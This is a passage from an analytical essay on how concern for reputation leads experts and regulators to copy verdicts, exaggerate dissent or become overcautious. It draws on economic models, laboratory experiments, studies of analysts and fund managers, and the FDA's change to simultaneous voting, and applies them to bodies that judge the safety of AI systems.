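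Prat also found that openness about verdicts and openness about results work best together. An expert tempted to conform is deterred only by the fear that events will prove her wrong, so the more reliably the public learns about results, the more safely it can see verdicts too. If developers had to report incidents, for example, it would be safer to publish each institute's conclusions.

Prat advised keeping a decision secret until people can see its consequences. This would suit an institute whose main purpose was to build a record of accuracy, but not one meant to warn the public, because the warning would arrive after the harm. A regulator also could not hide for long that it had blocked a well-known system. Central banks can delay publication more easily, so their records are a better place to test the theory.

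### Blocking a system to avoid being tested

A regulator can also protect its reputation by blocking a system, since nobody then learns whether the decision was right. Lukyanov and Vlasova make this point with a model that also gives the level of confidence at which an adviser will recommend the risky option.

Let p be a regulator's confidence that a system is safe. If it passes the system, its reputation rises by G when all goes well and falls by L when the system causes harm. If it blocks the system, its reputation stays where it was. Passing the system is better for its reputation only if the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. Rearranging this gives the cutoff:

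p > L / (L + G)

With a loss of 0.4 and a gain of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), so the regulator passes only systems that it is more than 80 per cent sure are safe. If it cares only about its reputation, how strongly it cares makes no difference, because doubling both numbers leaves the cutoff at 80 per cent.

These numbers would fit a regulator whose reputation was already 0.9, since it could rise by only 0.1 but fall much further. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that the best-regarded advisers are the most cautious if the loss grows relative to the gain as reputation rises. These advisers recommend the risky option less often than others, but their risky recommendations succeed more often.

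The weakness of this calculation is that it treats the gain and the loss as fixed, when both depend on what the public expects. Suppose people know that the regulator passes only systems above the 80 per cent cutoff, and that on average 90 per cent of these turn out to be safe. A harmful system would then surprise them far more than another safe one. If the decision to pass a system tells people nothing about the regulator's ability, the regulator's reputation must stay the same on average across the systems it passes. A gain of 0.1 nine times out of ten therefore requires a loss of 0.9 the tenth time. This larger loss raises the cutoff to 90 per cent, which raises the public's expectations again. A regulator that cared only about its reputation would keep raising the cutoff until it passed no systems.

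A regulator presumably also cares whether useful systems reach the public. When Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich give their adviser a stake in the result as well as in her reputation, the cutoff settles at a definite level, but it is still too high. The public judges every recommendation by the average one, and an adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend a project knows that hers is worse than average. In a numerical example, she should recommend any project with more than a 50 per cent chance of success, but she waits for 52.5 per cent. This effect is much smaller than the 80 per cent cutoff suggests, although a regulator with less of a stake in the result would be more cautious.

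Lukyanov and colleagues propose protecting advisers after a failure, for instance by guaranteeing that they will keep their posts. In the same example, this costs 39 per cent less than a bonus for success, because most of the bonuses would go to advisers who were confident enough to recommend their projects anyway. A safety regulator would need to use such protection carefully, because a regulatory failure could injure people who had no say in the decision.

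A companion model, *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), is closer to the position of a licensing body. A project can go ahead only if an expert releases a favourable certificate, and the client then decides how much effort to put into the project. When effort is easier for the client, success is more likely, but a failure is also harder to blame on the client. The expert may respond by withholding certificates that she would otherwise have released. Similarly, if a developer took every reasonable precaution and its system still caused a disaster, people would scrutinise the regulator that had approved it more closely.

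This expert withholds certificates only if she dislikes risk to her future income. Her favourable certificates are all equally strong, so releasing one leaves her reputation unchanged on average. Excessive caution therefore arises only when an adviser is surer of some projects than of others or dislikes risk to her career. Lukyanov and Vlasova credit a 2023 model by Camara and Dupuis with the idea that experts may want to avoid judgment. In that model, an expert can escape evaluation by recommending inaction, and consumers' willingness to take part determines whether anyone learns how good the advice was.

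An institute that can only comment does not have this protection, because if the developer ignores its warning and releases the system, the outcome will show whether the warning was right. Suppose a warning, like an approval, raises the institute's reputation by 0.1 if it proves right and lowers it by 0.4 if it proves wrong. If developers ignore every warning, approving and warning carry the same risk, and the cutoff for approval is 50 per cent. If developers ignore half of the warnings, the cutoff is 60 per cent. It reaches 80 per cent only if a warning always keeps the system off the market.

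The same calculation applies to a regulator that can block a system only in its own territory. If the European Commission kept a model out of Europe while Americans went on using it, the American experience would show whether the Commission had been right. Blocking prevents this test only if other countries also block the system or the developer gives up on it. A regulator that wanted to avoid being tested would therefore want others to follow its decision, whereas the first manager in Scharfstein and Stein's model has no such interest in what others decide.

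### Publishing conflicts of interest without names

Concern for reputation can also make experts more honest when they would otherwise follow their interests. In *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) considered a panel whose members each have an "orientation", such as a financial tie or an institutional loyalty, that favours one conclusion. A member whose evidence points the other way must weigh what she would personally lose by defying her orientation against the reputation she could gain by being right.

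An auditor who knows the members' orientations can publish each member's orientation by name, publish nothing, or publish only how many members lean each way. The members' verdicts appear under their names in all three cases. The auditor announces the policy in advance but releases any information about orientations only after the members have submitted sealed verdicts. When the panel is very large and almost every member follows her own orientation, the reputational reward for following contrary evidence is four times as large if the auditor publishes nothing as it is if the auditor names orientations, and five times as large if the auditor publishes only the number leaning each way.

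Naming the conflicts works worst because it gives members an excuse. If an expert with ties to a developer calls its system safe and it proves dangerous, people who know about her ties will blame those more than her competence. Secrecy removes the excuse and makes the reward four times as large. Publishing the count works slightly better than secrecy because people can compare it with the verdicts. If six of ten members lean towards "safe" but only five give that verdict, at least one has probably gone against her leaning, and this affects how people interpret every member's verdict.

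The count has this advantage only in panels of ten or more. On the same scale, it gives a reward of about 3.1 in a panel of five, which is less than secrecy gives, and 4.8 in a panel of fifty. The gap between naming and secrecy shrinks as members become more candid. If they follow contrary evidence half the time, secrecy is only a little more than twice as effective as naming. If they always follow it, the two policies are equally effective.

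The ratio also depends on simplifying assumptions. Members do not know their own ability, their evidence and orientations are independent, each orientation is equally common, and the truth eventually comes out. Even under these assumptions, publishing the count does not guarantee candour, because members could instead settle into an equilibrium where each follows her orientation. Members also vote without hearing one another, so they cannot copy or persuade each other.

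For any given behaviour by the members, the public loses no evidence about whether the system is dangerous if the auditor publishes only the count and withholds the names. But this takes away the excuse only if the conflicts are really secret, and an AI expert's past employers and grants are often easy to look up.

### Conditions behind each prediction

The table lists the main conditions under which these models predict each behaviour, and what that behaviour would look like to someone who could compare private evidence with public verdicts.

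| Prediction | Main conditions | Pattern in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Bodies judge in turn and see earlier verdicts. They know little about their own ability. Able bodies tend to make the same errors, or the earlier verdict matches what people already expected. | Later bodies set aside their own tests to agree with earlier verdicts. |
| Exaggerated dissent | Bodies know how able they are and the audience does not, or only the most accurate body wins a prize. A well-regarded body may also contradict a weaker rival if the truth seldom comes out. | Verdicts differ more than the private evidence does. New bodies overreact to their findings, and older ones stand by past verdicts. |
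| United front | Members discuss the evidence in private and decide jointly. Outsiders treat disagreement as a sign that someone is less able. | Members disagree in private and are unanimous in public. |
| Excessive caution | Blocking a system prevents anyone from learning whether it was safe, while a harmful approval is visible. The regulator is surer of some systems than of others, or dislikes risk to its career. | The regulator blocks systems that its own evidence favours, and the few it passes seldom cause harm. |

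## Laboratory experiments on reputation, conformity and blame

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what an official's own evidence indicated. In an experiment, they supply the evidence, often as a coloured ball drawn from a jar. They can also add or remove the reward for looking competent while leaving everything else the same.

### Copying with and without a reputational reward

The experiment closest to the case of the two institutes took place in Heidelberg. Roider and Voskort (2016), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, asked 90 students to choose between two assets, one worth 10 points and the other worth nothing. Three investors chose in turn, and each saw the earlier purchases and a private signal. Half of the investors were able, with signals that were right 90 per cent of the time. The other half had signals no better than a coin toss, and nobody knew which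 kind they were.

Prices made it unprofitable to follow better-informed predecessors. Suppose the first two investors bought asset A and the third investor's signal favours B. A is still 70 per cent likely to be the valuable asset, so it is worth 7 points on average, but its price has risen to 9.3. B is worth 3 points on average and costs 3, so an investor who wants only to make money should buy B.

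In a second round, a third of the students became employers. They saw what each investor had bought and which asset had proved valuable, and bid to hire the investors. An able investor was worth 20 points to an employer, and each investor received the winning bid as a wage. Theory predicts that, with wages at stake, the third investor will copy the first two if their purchases match, even if her own signal contradicts them.

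About 42 per cent of the investors did so, but about 44 per cent had done the same in the first round, when there were no employers to impress. Without that first round, the experiment would have looked like good evidence of reputational herding. Roider and Voskort attribute the copying to simple imitation. Some students may instead have wanted to back the likelier winner whatever it cost, which would be closer to informational herding.

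The experiment is weaker evidence that reputation has no effect. Early investors sometimes ignored their own signals, so their purchases revealed less than the theory assumes. Roider and Voskort calculate that a third investor who knew this would have lost 0.4 to 1.9 points by copying them, even after counting the wages employers actually offered. Every student also played the round without wages first and may have carried over habits from it.

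### Hiding an unexpected result

Reputation had a clearer effect in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani 2022), a Milan experiment on a single reporter who had no predecessor to copy. The reporter saw the coloured shell of a ball but not its core. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, and otherwise it came from an urn where the shell gave no clue to the core. The reporter did not know which urn had been used.

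The reporter told an evaluator the colour of the shell. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. This estimate set the reporter's pay, so an estimate of 60 per cent earned her 60 cents.

Most cores were blue, 60 per cent of them in one treatment and 80 per cent in the other. Reporters could call an orange shell blue, but could not call a blue shell orange. A reporter with an orange shell was therefore in a similar position to Institute B's director when her tests contradict what everyone already believes. The reporter had to state the colour she had seen, not her best guess about the core, so the fact that most cores were blue gave her no honest reason to call an orange shell blue.

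When 60 per cent of cores were blue, the core under an orange shell was orange two-thirds of the time. When 80 per cent were blue, a core under an orange shell was still more likely to be blue, so an honest report of "orange" would probably look like a mistake. The table shows what a reporter with an orange shell could expect to earn if the evaluator believed every report.

| | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
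|---|---|---|
| Reports "orange" honestly | 44 cents | 29 cents |
| Reports "blue" | 22 cents | 38 cents |

Once they had some experience of the game, reporters planned to be honest 49 per cent of the time in the first treatment, where in theory everyone could have been honest, and 37 per cent of the time in the second, where in theory nobody would have been. About 30 per cent of reporters were mostly honest in both treatments, although in the second an honest report of an orange shell cost them about 10 cents on average. Only 15 per cent changed their behaviour between treatments as the theory predicts.

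The 12-point difference between treatments is the best evidence here that reputation matters. The overall amount of lying is harder to interpret, because reporters' pay always depended on the evaluator's opinion and some reporters may have misunderstood the game.

Reporters lied more often when 80 per cent of cores were blue, so a report of "blue" was weaker evidence about them in that treatment. Evaluators should therefore have reacted less to whether the report proved right, but they reacted more. When a report of "blue" proved wrong, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30 per cent on average, whereas the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44 per cent. Meloso and colleagues found that this pattern fits evaluators who mistake accuracy for honesty. An audience like this would trust an institute that always repeated the accepted view, as long as that view held up.

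In another treatment, the human evaluators were replaced by a computer programmed to treat every report as true. The share of honest plans rose to about 66 per cent when 60 per cent of cores were blue, but did not change when 80 per cent were. Most reporters seem to need both an uncertain outcome and a trusting audience before they will reveal an unwelcome result. Meloso and colleagues advise clients to rely on experts most where the outcome is most uncertain. By that reasoning, a clearance for an unfamiliar kind of AI system would deserve more trust than a clearance for one that everyone already thought safe.

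### Panels under observation

The participants in Heidelberg and Milan did not know their own ability. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2018) told participants their ability and let them talk to one another before they decided. The details are in a 2016 draft of the article.

In each of 20 rounds, a two-member panel had to decide whether a jar was red or blue. On average, a quarter of members were well informed and received a ball that always matched the jar. The others received a ball that matched it only 55 per cent of the time. The members reported their colours to each other in a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The panel chose red only if both members voted for it.

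A third student, the observer, then learned the true colour and estimated how likely the members were to be well informed. The members' pay depended only on this estimate. The 132 students, all from universities in Zurich, earned about 57 Swiss francs each for two hours. Sessions differed in what the observer could see.

| | Joint decision only | Decision and votes | Decision, votes and discussion |
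|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed members who reported their ball truthfully | 100% | 76.0% | 97.9% |
| Other members who reported their ball truthfully | 97.5% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was red | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Wrong decisions overall | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |

When observers saw only the joint decision, poorly informed members readily admitted their ignorance, and they always changed their vote if a colleague whose ball was the other colour claimed to be well informed. When observers could follow the discussion, half of all claims to be well informed were false, and fewer than half of the poorly informed members deferred to a colleague who made one. They would have done better to defer, because the colleague's ball was still right about three times in four, but changing their minds in public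 would have revealed that they had been unsure.

Concern for reputation made these members stick to their own evidence even when a colleague's was better. This is the opposite of herding, and an outsider could easily have mistaken it for independent thinking.

Openness made one kind of error more common and another less common. Suppose red means a dangerous AI system and both members must agree to block it. In those terms, opening the discussion to observers raised the rate of missed dangers from 26 to 51 per cent and cut the rate of false alarms from 28 to 16 per cent. If both members had to agree to pass a system, the same stubbornness would have led to more false alarms instead.

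The most surprising result came when observers saw the votes but not the discussion. Fehrler and Hughes had predicted the same accuracy as under secrecy, since members could still speak freely in private. But 19 per cent of well-informed members lied to their colleagues about the colour of their ball, and another 5 per cent kept silent. Observers judged each member by her own vote, so a well-informed member lost nothing if the panel decided wrongly, and she stood out more if her colleague voted wrongly. This result is a reason not to publish a safety panel's votes while keeping its discussions private. The experiment may overstate the danger, because the students had no stake in the decision itself, whereas members of a safety panel presumably care whether a dangerous system is approved.

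### Wrong alone and wrong together

The employers in Heidelberg stated what they would offer the third investor after every possible sequence of purchases, so their offers provide a small test of whether an audience forgives a shared error more easily than a solitary one. The table shows the average offers of all 30 employers when the first two investors had bought the same asset.

| | Right alone | Wrong alone | Right together | Wrong together |
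|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage offer, in points | 10.0 | 1.7 | 9.4 | 3.4 |

On average, investors who were wrong along with both predecessors received offers twice as high as those who were wrong alone, a difference worth about 34 euro cents. If only one predecessor had made the same mistake, the average offer was in between, at 2.5 or 3.0 points. But investors who were right alone received slightly higher offers than those who were right along with others, contrary to Keynes's stronger claim and to Scharfstein and Stein's model. Roider and Voskort warn that most of the differences between wages were not statistically significant, so these results are only suggestive.

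Employers also had a sensible reason to judge shared errors less harshly. An investor who joined two others might have been copying them, and if so, her failure was weak evidence about her own signal. Because the signals in this experiment were independent, employers could not conclude that the same bad luck had misled several able people, as the audience does in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

A larger study tested whether people blame a radiologist less for an error when an AI system makes the same one. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest (Medicine@Brown, 2025). According to AZmed, a radiology AI company, 72.9 per cent of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when an AI system had caught it, compared with 50.0 per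 cent when the AI had missed it too. For the chest abnormality, a lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent.

Most of this difference seems to come from extra blame for the radiologist whom the AI contradicted. Bernstein warned that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed it too.

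The jurors may have been reasoning about the evidence rather than punishing the radiologist simply for disagreeing with the AI. If the AI found the bleed, a careful radiologist could probably have found it too. Consistent with this, the share who found the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the proportion siding against a radiologist who had agreed with the AI also fell, from a half to a third, when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

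The radiologist's mistake corresponds to a safety regulator passing a dangerous system after another body has warned against it. The study therefore supports the prediction that regulators will copy warnings. It does not cover the error that the director of Institute B fears most, a false alarm that contradicts another body's clearance. No experiment appears to compare how severely officials are punished for repeating another official's mistaken verdict and for making the same mistake alone.

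### Passing the decision to someone else

Experimenters have measured much more precisely how far blame moves when one person delegates a decision to another. Delegating differs from copying, since a regulator who repeats a verdict still makes the decision herself. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, divided students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to herself and a second player and one each to the remaining two. She could also leave the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. One of the two recipients could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

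When the first player chose the unfair split herself, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from her. When she delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, they took an average of 1.31 points from her and 3.96 from the second player. The two players together lost about five points in both cases, so delegating hardly reduced the total blame but shifted most of it to the person who made the final choice.

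First players seem to have anticipated that recipients would spare them if they delegated. Only 17 per cent delegated when recipients could not punish, compared with 56 per cent when they could. In a ten-round version, recipients kept sparing the player who delegated, and delegation became more common.

Leaving the choice to a die gave less protection. First players who did so lost 2.98 points if the result was unfair, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair split themselves. A fixed scoring rule might likewise protect an official from blame less than an outside commission would, although a scoring rule, unlike a die, is meant to give accurate answers.

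Blame can fall on people with little choice. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that recipients punished an intermediary more when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes than when the first player chose one directly. But bringing in another person can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, a spokesperson announced a decision that someone else had made, and recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily.

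These recipients knew which split was unfair, and they punished greed rather than a mistake about the facts. If the pattern did carry over to safety verdicts, an advisory institute might attract some of the blame, but a regulator that passed a system by copying the institute's verdict would still take most of it, because people mainly blamed whoever had the final say.

### Students and senior officials

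The sums in these experiments were small. In Zurich, a poorly informed member who deferred to a colleague in front of an observer lost 0.65 francs on average. Someone willing to lose that much to be honest may behave differently when her job is at stake, so the experiments could understate the influence of reputation. They could also overstate it, because most of them removed the reasons an official has to resist it, such as professional pride, a legal duty or fear that someone will be hurt. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the share of students who lied or copied is a poor guide to how many officials would.

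Comparisons between treatments are more likely to carry over to officials. The Zurich panels behaved differently depending on what the observer could see, even though the task and the kind of members stayed the same. But these students played many rounds with changing partners and usually learned the truth within minutes, whereas an official works with the same colleagues for years, may judge only a few important cases and may never learn whether she was right.

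The experiments may be a better guide to how audiences judge officials than to how officials behave. Like the participants, most members of the public who judge a regulator after an accident are not experts, and Bernstein's mock jurors were ordinary American adults doing a task that real jurors do. But ministers and future employers know more about the officials they judge, and have longer to think about it, than students reading numbers on a screen.

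## Evidence from financial analysts and fund managers

Economists first tested the theory on stock analysts and fund managers, because public records show how far these professionals departed from their peers and what happened to their careers. Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the average of the current forecasts for a company is called the consensus. If career concerns cause herding, people who have not yet established a reputation should lose the most by departing from the consensus, and so should stay closest to it.

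### The career cost of standing apart

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, even when their accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised more often. These habits are consistent with copying, since analysts who wait can see what others have forecast, but novices may simply need more time.

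*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) measured how often 453 managers of American stock funds lost their posts between 1992 and 1994. It counted managers as having lost their posts if they left the fund and did not go on to manage more money elsewhere. By this measure, 15.5 per cent of managers lost their posts each year, though some of them had probably left by choice.

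Chevalier and Ellison then calculated how far each manager's fund departed from the average of similar funds in its choice of industries and in two kinds of risk. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in a manager's yearly chance of losing their job when the departure was one standard deviation larger, comparing managers with similar returns.

| | Unusual choice of industries | Unusual level of risk specific to the fund | Unusual bet on the whole market |
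|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35, did worse than the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Age 35, did better than the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Age 45, did worse than the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Age 45, did better than the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only the figures of 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 are statistically significant, and all three concern managers who did worse than the market. Being wrong alone therefore clearly hurt managers, especially young ones. There is no firm evidence that being right alone also hurt them, as Keynes's stronger claim would require.

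Young managers behaved as if they knew this. A manager ten years younger than the average of 44 stayed 11 or 12 per cent closer to the norm on all three measures.

Employers may have had another reason to punish unusual portfolios. A company that sells a "growth fund" has promised its customers a certain style of investment, and they may complain if the manager does something else. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's flagship fund. The press criticised him for concentrating on technology stocks in 1995, although he beat 80 per cent of growth funds that year, and he left after moving heavily into cash and bonds in 1996. If employers punished managers for breaking a promise to customers, rather than for seeming incompetent, that part of the penalty would not reflect career concerns in the economists' sense.

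### Caution or weak evidence

Young analysts may also stay near the consensus because their own evidence is weak, which would make doing so reasonable. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, show that an analyst's distance from the consensus depends on how good her information is as well as on whether she skews her forecast.

Suppose an experienced analyst should give her own research half the weight in her forecast and the consensus the other half, while a novice should give his own research only 40 per cent. If both are honest, the novice's forecast will be about 11 per cent closer to the consensus on average, according to Chen and Jiang's formula. Fund managers' portfolios are not forecasts, but a modest difference in knowledge could evidently produce a gap as large as the one Chevalier and Ellison found. Older managers may well be better informed,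 because they have survived many rounds of dismissals.

The same problem affects evidence that fund managers trade together. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010) cites several studies in which managers traded excessively in the direction of other managers' recent trades. It also quotes Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Banque de France, who said in 2001 that some market operators had decided "it is better to be wrong along with everybody else". Trichet may have been right about their motives, but we cannot infer those motives from the trades alone.

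### A test that allows for common evidence

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati devised a test for herding in *Who herds?* (2006) that compares each forecast with the earnings the company eventually reports. Suppose the consensus for a company is 100 cents a share. An analyst combines this with her own research and concludes that earnings are equally likely to be above or below 110 cents, with a standard deviation of 10 cents. If she publishes 110, earnings will fall below her forecast half the time. If she herds, moving her forecast towards the consensus and publishing 104, earnings will fall below it 27 per cent of the time. If she anti-herds, moving it away from the consensus and publishing 116, earnings will fall below it 73 per cent of the time.

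A forecast "overshoots" if actual earnings fall on the same side of it as the consensus. Honest forecasts overshoot half the time, herding forecasts less often and anti-herding forecasts more often. With enough forecasts, a researcher can tell which way analysts are shading them without seeing the analysts' private estimates.

Shared information does not bias this test. If every analyst reads the same company announcement and honestly moves from 100 to 110, the forecasts will be identical, but each is still as likely to be too high as too low. If an unforeseen recession then lowers all companies' earnings by 5 cents, an honest forecast of 110, above the consensus, will be too high 69 per cent of the time. An honest forecast of 90 for a similar company, below the consensus, will be too low only 31 per cent of the time. The test averages these two rates, which brings the result back to 50 per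 cent.

An analyst who defers to the consensus exactly as much as the evidence justifies will also overshoot half the time, so the test does not count sensible informational herding as herding. A rate below 50 per cent would show that analysts deferred too much, but not whether they did so for the sake of their reputations or because they disliked standing out.

Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, issuing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. This is the opposite of what the two-manager model predicts.

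Chen and Jiang used a similar test on 1.37 million forecasts made between 1985 and 2001. Forecasts above the consensus overshot 67 per cent of the time, and those below it 41 per cent. The average of the two rates, 54 per cent, suggests mild anti-herding overall, but analysts exaggerated good news and stayed too close to the consensus when they had bad news.

The tendency to forecast good news boldly and bad news timidly was stronger among analysts whose employers would later earn fees by selling the company's shares or bonds, so Chen and Jiang conclude that analysts were trying to please the companies they covered. Timid forecasts made for this reason could easily be mistaken for reputational herding. Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely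 to move to a better job. An AI institute that relies on developers for access might similarly announce good results boldly and bad ones timidly, even if no other institute had tested the system.

Anti-herding might also come from overconfidence. If so, exaggeration should depend on an analyst's past success and not on her true ability. Chen and Jiang estimated ability from how often an analyst's forecasts moved the consensus closer to the right answer. Among analysts with similar track records, the less able exaggerated more, which suggests that many were deliberately trying to look better informed than they were.

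Analysts also weighted their own information more accurately early in their careers, when a mistake most damages their reputation. The novices studied by Hong and colleagues may therefore have stayed near the consensus partly because they had more reason to be accurate, in which case career concerns made them more honest.

### Results that have held and results that have not

The link between experience and boldness has held up best. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with more experience or a better record of accuracy were more likely to make bold forecasts. The economist Owen Lamont had similarly found that macroeconomic forecasters between 1971 and 1989 moved further from the consensus as they grew older. But these findings don't show why novices are cautious, since experienced forecasters tend to have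 both better information and more secure jobs.

Researchers disagree more about the effect of a high reputation. John Graham's 1999 study of investment newsletters found that the more reputable ones were more likely to herd, according to *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes* (2013). The newsletters followed Value Line, a widely read investment survey. *Anomalous Returns in a Neural Network Equity-Ranking Predictor* (2008) adds that they herded more when their ability was low and when their signals were highly correlated.

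In the two-manager model, correlated signals favour reputational herding over informational herding. However, the newsletter result is convincing only if the study fully removed the effect of shared evidence.

Lamont's result is hard to reconcile with Graham's if forecasters gain reputation as they age. More recent evidence also weighs against Graham's result. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, which helps to separate the effect of reputation from that of skill. The results fit a model in which a higher reputation makes people less likely to herd, because it gives them confidence in their own signals and protects them if they are wrong. This is better evidence than a comparison of famous and obscure newsletters, which may differ in many other ways.

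Findings on whether forecasters herd on average depend heavily on the test used. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied monthly forecasts of nine currencies from 1995 to 2024. When they related forecasters' revisions to the current consensus, 86 per cent of cases pointed to herding, compared with 44 per cent when they used an earlier consensus. The current consensus includes news that reached everyone at about the same time, so much of the apparent herding was probably forecasters responding to the same news. Results from tests based on forecast errors, including the one by Bernhardt and colleagues, leaned towards anti-herding.

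*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* reaches the opposite conclusion using a natural experiment. When two brokerages merge, the number of analysts forecasting a company's earnings can fall for reasons unrelated to the company. In theory, if analysts want their forecasts to be close to one another, the forecasts should spread out as the number of analysts falls. The paper reports strong evidence of this incentive to herd. The use of mergers makes the result hard to dismiss, but it depends on a particular model of how analysts respond to one another. Analysts could also have reasons other than reputation for wanting to be close to others.

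Analysts also recommend whether to buy or sell a stock, and here the evidence for herding is stronger. *Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found that share prices reacted more to new recommendations that moved away from the consensus than to those that moved towards it. Investors apparently assumed that analysts tend to herd, and so treated a departure as more informative. An earlier study by Ivo Welch, summarised in *A Peer-based Model of Fat-tailed Outcomes*, found that a recommendation strongly influenced the next two by other analysts, whether or not it proved correct. Analysts who copied only to learn from one another would probably follow good recommendations more than bad ones, provided they could tell the difference.

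A safety verdict is more like a stock recommendation than an earnings forecast. An analyst who disagrees slightly with a forecast of 100 cents can publish 103, but an institute that must call a system either acceptable or dangerous cannot express slight disagreement. The evidence on recommendations is therefore probably the better guide to how safety bodies behave, and it is less reassuring than the evidence on forecasts.

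Copying can also harm a group even when it helps the person who copies. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* examined forecasts of 1,317 earnings announcements by users who could choose to look at other people's forecasts first. Those who looked made more accurate forecasts, but the consensus became less accurate because they gave too little weight to their own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma's example of a line of investors would predict this loss, which can occur even when no one is concerned about reputation.

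### How a regulator's position differs

Analysts make far more judgments than regulators. Those in Chen and Jiang's sample averaged about 258 forecasts each, so one mistake hardly changed an established analyst's record. An AI institute may publish only a few verdicts a year, and each could change its reputation considerably. This should make it more tempting to copy others' verdicts, since the institute's record may stay as short as a new analyst's for years. In Chevalier and Ellison's study of fund managers, returns ten percentage points below average raised a 34-year-old's risk of losing the job by 14 percentage points, but a 44-year-old's by only 7.

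The small number of verdicts also makes herding hard to detect. A researcher would need about 200 independent forecasts with known outcomes to have an 80 per cent chance of telling an overshooting rate of 40 per cent from the 50 per cent expected of honest forecasters. No AI oversight body is likely to have that many soon, and verdicts of "acceptable" or "dangerous" would be too imprecise for the test anyway.

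Companies report earnings every quarter, so analysts soon learn whether their forecasts were right. Chen and Jiang found that analysts distorted their forecasts less as the announcement approached, perhaps because investors remember recent errors best. A safety regulator may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right, or may never find out. This delay weakens the main incentive to be accurate, which could encourage regulators to exaggerate their disagreements as well as to copy each other. Copying seems the greater danger, since its advantage in the two-manager model grows slightly if the outcome is never revealed.

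Job security, however, probably makes ordinary regulatory staff less likely than fund managers to copy others. Fund companies dismiss managers readily, whereas many civil servants have secure jobs and fixed pay, so being wrong alone is less likely to end their careers. The effect would be weaker for a director whom a minister can dismiss at will.

But an open labour market also rewards people for standing out. Yin and Zhang found in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* that analysts who were behind partway through a contest for promotion or a star ranking became bolder, especially the inexperienced ones. A civil servant who correctly dissents may get neither a promotion nor an offer from a rival institute. Without such prizes, regulators have less reason than analysts to anti-herd. The anti-herding that Bernhardt and colleagues found among analysts is therefore weak evidence that regulators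 would be as willing to depart from the consensus.

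## What happened when US drug advisers stopped voting one after another

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs and high-risk medical devices, and it asks committees of outside experts for advice on the hardest cases. Members of the drug committees voted aloud, one after another, until 2007, when they began voting at the same time and could no longer copy one another's votes. Because the FDA publishes word-for-word transcripts, researchers can check whether members disagreed more after the change.

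A committee typically has about a dozen voting members, most of them doctors or scientists. Regular members serve for four years, and the FDA adds temporary members with relevant expertise for particular meetings. Committees also have a consumer representative and sometimes a patient representative. The company and FDA staff present the trial results, and the members question them, discuss the case and then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA doesn't have to take the committee's advice, but it follows it in full 84 per cent of the time, according to *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024). In September 2025, KFF Health News reported that the FDA was seeking to abandon expert reviews of new drugs (cited in Worst Pills, Best Pills).

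Under the old procedure, the chair chose which end of the table would start, and members voted one by one in seat order. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, a painkiller later withdrawn from the market, the chair called first on a Dr Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question" (quoted in Newham and Midjord, 2021, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*). The transcript does not show whether Katona wanted to learn from the others' votes or to avoid making an awkward decision alone.

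The FDA changed the procedure because it worried about "momentum", meaning that early votes might sway later ones. Members now vote at the same time by pressing buttons, then take turns publicly stating how they voted and why. The new procedure prevents both informational and reputational herding, which limits what the change can show about members' motives.

### The fall in unanimous votes

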